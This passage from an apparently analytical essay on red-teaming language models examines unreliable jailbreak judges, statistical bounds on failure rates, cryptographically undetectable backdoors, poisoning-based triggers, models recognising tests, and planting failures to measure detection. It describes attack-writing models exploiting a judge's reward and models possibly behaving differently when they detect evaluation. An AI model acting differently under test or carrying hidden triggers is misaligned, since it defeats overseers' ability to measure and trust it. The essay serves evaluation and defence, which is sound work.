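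Existing judges are much less accurate than that on difficult answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 answers to harmful requests. The most accurate judge, a classifier trained for the task, caught 97.4 percent of the harmful answers, and 83.5 percent of the answers it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 52 of the 326 safe answers, or 16 percent. The other three, small chat models prompted to act as judges, wrongly flagged fewer safe answers but caught only 6 to 65 percent of the harmful ones.

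Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the classifier's precision, which was 0.835 on a set where 45 percent of the answers were harmful. This works only if harmful answers are about as common in the new data. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 16 percent of all answers. Multiplying by 0.835 would then give a failure rate of 13.4 percent, more than 1,000 times too high. Safe answers in ordinary conversations are probably easier to judge, so the classifier would raise fewer false alarms there, but a tester would have to measure how many.

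### Searches that find the judge's mistakes

Random samples contain the judge's mistakes at their natural rate, but a search guided by the judge's score targets any high-scoring answer, including safe ones that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gets a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 gets a safe answer that the judge scores just as highly. A search that found every high-scoring answer would return about 100 mistakes for every real failure.

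Jones and colleagues had this problem with ARCA, so they scored toxicity token by token. That simpler score is harder for the search to exploit than a neural classifier, but it misses insults made up of harmless words.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) checked how many answers flagged by one automated judge were harmful. They ran five kinds of attack on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 of the flagged answers. Only 1,437, or 22 percent, were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The labelling standard was broad, since an answer that complied with a request counted as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

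They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful. The judges did only slightly better than guessing. The classifier that was 90 percent accurate in Gao's test was right about only 45 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests. The test was unusually hard because it left out every answer the first judge had considered safe, including most of the obvious refusals.

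Repeated attempts also inflate measured success rates. The Best-of-N attack makes random changes to the characters in a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers, independently each time, 500 attempts have a 99.3 percent chance of producing at least one flag even if the model never gives a harmful answer. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

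A model trained to write attacks can learn to exploit a judge too. Padmakumar and colleagues saw more of this in early experiments, when they trained the model for one goal at a time and used a single fixed detector to supply the reward. One detector looked for a pattern of characters that could leak personal data, and it counted an answer as a success even though the answer contained a placeholder instead of the user's address. They found no significant cases when they trained on many goals with varied prompts and had a language model grade the answers against written criteria. They changed several things at once, so it is unclear which helped.

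### Failures nobody has defined

An automated judge usually looks for failures that someone has already described. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that searching for such failures has limited value, because developers could use the same judge to filter the model's outputs. Jones and colleagues give reasons to search anyway. Filters also block harmless text, which can hurt some groups of users more than others, and filtering may be too slow when a model is instructing a robot or a car. A search can also uncover failures that its score only partly describes.

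Casper and colleagues propose a procedure for testers who start with only a general idea of what a failure might be:

1. **Explore:** Sample many outputs from the target model, group similar ones and take examples from every group.
2. **Establish:** Read the examples, decide what counts as a failure, label them and train a classifier on the labels.
3. **Exploit:** Use reinforcement learning to train another model to write prompts whose outputs the classifier flags, with a bonus for varied prompts.

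The first test used GPT-2-xl, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers. The classifier rated less than 1 percent of the sampled sentences as toxic, compared with 31 percent of the outputs from the trained prompts.

In the second experiment, the researchers looked for false statements by a version of GPT-3. Contractors labelled 20,000 of its statements as true or false by common knowledge, or as neither. The researchers added the third label because many samples were vague, obscure or matters of opinion. Classifiers trained on these labels rated 30 percent of the original statements as false, and 74 percent of the outputs from the trained prompts.

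The 74 percent figure is weak evidence that the outputs were false, because it comes from the same classifiers that supplied the reward. On examples kept out of training, these classifiers recognised only 44 percent of the false statements.

For comparison, Casper and colleagues repeated the search with classifiers trained on an existing collection of true and false claims. These classifiers rated 95 percent of the outputs as false, but the outputs showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. Many were toxic descriptions of violent events that made no factual claim. A tester who looked only at the scores would have preferred this search to the one that scored 74 percent. Replacing the human labels with labels from ChatGPT caused a similar problem.

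The procedure can help testers notice unexpected kinds of failure, but the exploring step still relies on ordinary samples. The 80,000 sentences sampled from GPT-2-xl would have a 92 percent chance of missing an output that occurs once in a million. The later search can go beyond the samples. With GPT-3, it settled on US politics, which the labelled statements rarely mentioned. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers had learned something general, but classifiers also tend to make more mistakes on topics they have rarely seen.

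### Checking the flags

The most direct remedy is for people to read the flagged answers. In the example with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, reading all 10,089 flagged answers would take about 168 hours at one minute each. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about nine real failures, enough to estimate the failure rate among the flagged answers with a relative error of about 33 percent.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirmed 1 percent of the false alarms, they would add about 100 false failures to the 90 real ones. They also disagree when the criterion is vague. In the GPT-3 experiment, two people gave the same label to only 60.5 percent of the statements.

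Adding a second automated judge takes less human work. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, and the tester keeps only the answers that both judges flag. Both would flag 81 of the 100 harmful answers and about 100 of the safe ones, so 45 percent of the remaining flags would be correct, up from 0.9 percent with one judge. The tester would lose nine of the harmful answers that the first judge had caught.

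In practice, judges often make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that three judges with an overall accuracy of 51 to 59 percent were right about only 17 to 30 percent of the answers that all the other judges had got wrong. If the second judge in the example repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 1.6 percent of their shared flags would be correct.

A tester who wants only the failure rate can correct for the judge's errors without identifying each failure. If the judge flags a share a of all answers, the corrected rate is

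P = (a − f)/(s − f).

In the example, a is 1.0089 percent, so the formula gives the true rate of 1 in 10,000. But the tester has to know f very precisely. If the judge's false alarm rate were really 1.01 percent and the tester still used 1 percent, the estimate would be about twice the true rate. If it were really 0.99 percent, the estimate would be negative. Measuring f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about a million safe answers with correct labels.

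Schwinn and colleagues also recommend collecting several flagged answers to each request before concluding that an attack worked. If each flag independently has a 22 percent chance of being correct, 12 flagged answers give about a 95 percent chance that at least one is harmful. This calculation doesn't apply to requests the model always refuses, because every flag on those is a false alarm.

### What a clean search leaves open

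A search may find no failures because there are none, or because the method was weak, the budget was too small, the prompts were the wrong kind or the judge missed the failures that occurred. When Padmakumar and colleagues tested their attack-writing model on unfamiliar goals, some success rates were zero because an earlier step had changed the goals so much that the detectors no longer matched them. A tester who saw only the zeros might have concluded that the target model was safe from these attacks.

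If a tester draws 3,000 prompts independently from a stated distribution D and sees no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate under D. The same number of unsuccessful search queries doesn't give that bound, because a search doesn't draw its prompts independently from D.

The upper bound on the rate of harmful answers also has to account for those the judge misses. If the judge catches a fraction s of harmful answers, the bound after n tests without a flag is 3/(sn). For 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.11 percent if the judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers, but 1.7 percent if it catches only 6 percent, like the weakest judge in Gao's comparison.

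The bound no longer holds when the prompts change. Suppose 99 percent of users' prompts still come from D and 1 percent come from a new source. All the new prompts might fail, so the upper bound rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 percent. If the new distribution D′ makes no prompt more than c times as likely as D does, there is a limit on how much the failure rate can grow:

P′ = Σ D′(x) p(x) ≤ c · Σ D(x) p(x) = cP,

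where p(x) is the elicitation probability of prompt x. No such c exists if users send prompts that D never produces, as people looking for ways around a model's training often do. Retraining the model or changing its decoding settings also ends the guarantee, because either one can change p(x).

Jones and colleagues wanted to certify that a model does not have a failure, which requires more than showing that an optimiser found none. They left this problem unresolved, and it may have no practical solution for some models.

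### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain assumptions from cryptography, someone who trains a model can hide a trigger in it, called a backdoor, that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

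The general method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the model. Ordinary inputs do not contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally on them. Someone with the secret key can add one by slightly changing an input, and the model then gives whatever output the trainer chose.

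A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. Testing more inputs is therefore hopeless in practice, and ordinary inputs give no near misses to guide the search. This result assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same unproven assumption.

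White-box access would not help the tester find a working trigger, though it might reveal the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a way to hide a backdoor in certain simple networks with one hidden layer, even from someone who can read all the weights. The trainer follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses. To tell the result apart from an honestly trained network, a tester would have to solve a problem that researchers believe is infeasible, either a lattice problem or sparse principal component analysis, depending on the network. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies the same standard, under which no efficient program can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with the full architecture and weights of both.

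These results matter most when a tester doesn't trust whoever trained the model. The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues apply to classifiers in which someone has deliberately planted a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish such triggers from weaknesses that arise naturally in training, which anyone might find and exploit without a secret key. Their theorem gives no reason to expect an ordinary model's accidental failures to be hidden this well.

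Kaneko (2026) narrows the worst case further in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, which considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of some training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it about as reliably. The attacker cannot use this method to teach the model a trigger rule that no efficient program could learn from examples.

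In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko compared two trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was easy to learn, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key was cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

This argument suggests that ordinary training examples are unlikely to produce a cryptographically hidden trigger by accident. But it doesn't help a tester find a first example of a trigger, and Kaneko notes that an attacker can make finding one hard by using rare triggers. An accidental failure could be just as hard to find if only a few unusual prompts cause it.

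Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't depend on finding a trigger. For example, the client could supply the random numbers for training, and the trainer could prove that it followed the agreed procedure. Producing the proof would take much more computation than training alone, and this defence is harder to apply when the client also relies on the trainer to design the procedure.

### When the model recognises the test

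A model can behave differently in tests and in real use without a secret key, as long as it can tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when asked directly, could identify nearly all conventional evaluations as tests. This doesn't show that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but an estimate of the failure rate should allow for that possibility.

Suppose a model recognises a share t of the tests and never fails those, but fails the rest at a rate r. The measured failure rate is then (1 − t)r. If t is 98.9 percent, roughly the share that GPT-5.2 identified, r is about 91 times the measured rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to r.

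If none of 3,000 conventional tests showed a failure, the upper bound on r would also rise from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent, because only about 33 of the tests would go unrecognised.

More realistic tests greatly reduce this problem. GPT-5.2 labelled only about 5 percent of both simulated and real conversations as tests. Even if it never failed in conversations it labelled as tests, the measured failure rate would be within 1 percent of the real one. Prompts from an optimiser often look unlike anything a user would write, so a model may recognise them as tests more easily.

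### Planting failures to test the search

Testers can measure how well a search works by planting failures for it to find. They train copies of the model to misbehave in response to chosen triggers, then have someone who doesn't know the triggers run the search. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted failures, the estimated detection rate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 68 to 99 percent. Planting can also remove the judge's errors from the measurement. Kaneko's models gave one fixed response to every trigger, so a program could check for an exact match.

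Jones and colleagues calculated the normalised success rates in their phrase test using only phrases that at least one search had reached. These rates can therefore serve as detection rates without anyone having to plant anything.

With a detection rate d, a tester can work out how much a clean search should change their mind. If the probability that the failure exists was q before the search, it is

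q(1 − d)/(1 − qd)

afterwards. The table assumes that q was 50 percent. Its first three detection rates are those for three-token phrases on GPT-2.

| Detection rate | Probability that the failure exists after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 4%, as for GBDA | 49% |
| 29%, as for AutoPrompt | 42% |
| 58%, as for ARCA | 30% |
| 90% | 9% |

If GBDA found no harmful outputs, that would be almost no evidence that the model is safe. Repeating a search helps less than these rates suggest, because runs of the same method often miss the same failures.

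A detection rate measured on planted failures applies only to similar failures. In Kaneko's experiments, an existing program for recovering triggers provided less reliable labels than exact ones, and more complex trigger rules required more extra examples to compensate. A rate measured on simple triggers could therefore be too high for complicated ones. Planting a failure may also leave traces in the model's activations that an accidental failure would not, and a search method developed on planted failures could come to depend on those traces.

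Testers can learn more from the measurement by planting several kinds of failure, varying the trigger's complexity and the elicitation probability, and reporting a detection rate for each kind. But they can plant only the kinds they have thought of, so they cannot measure how well the search would find a kind that nobody has imagined.
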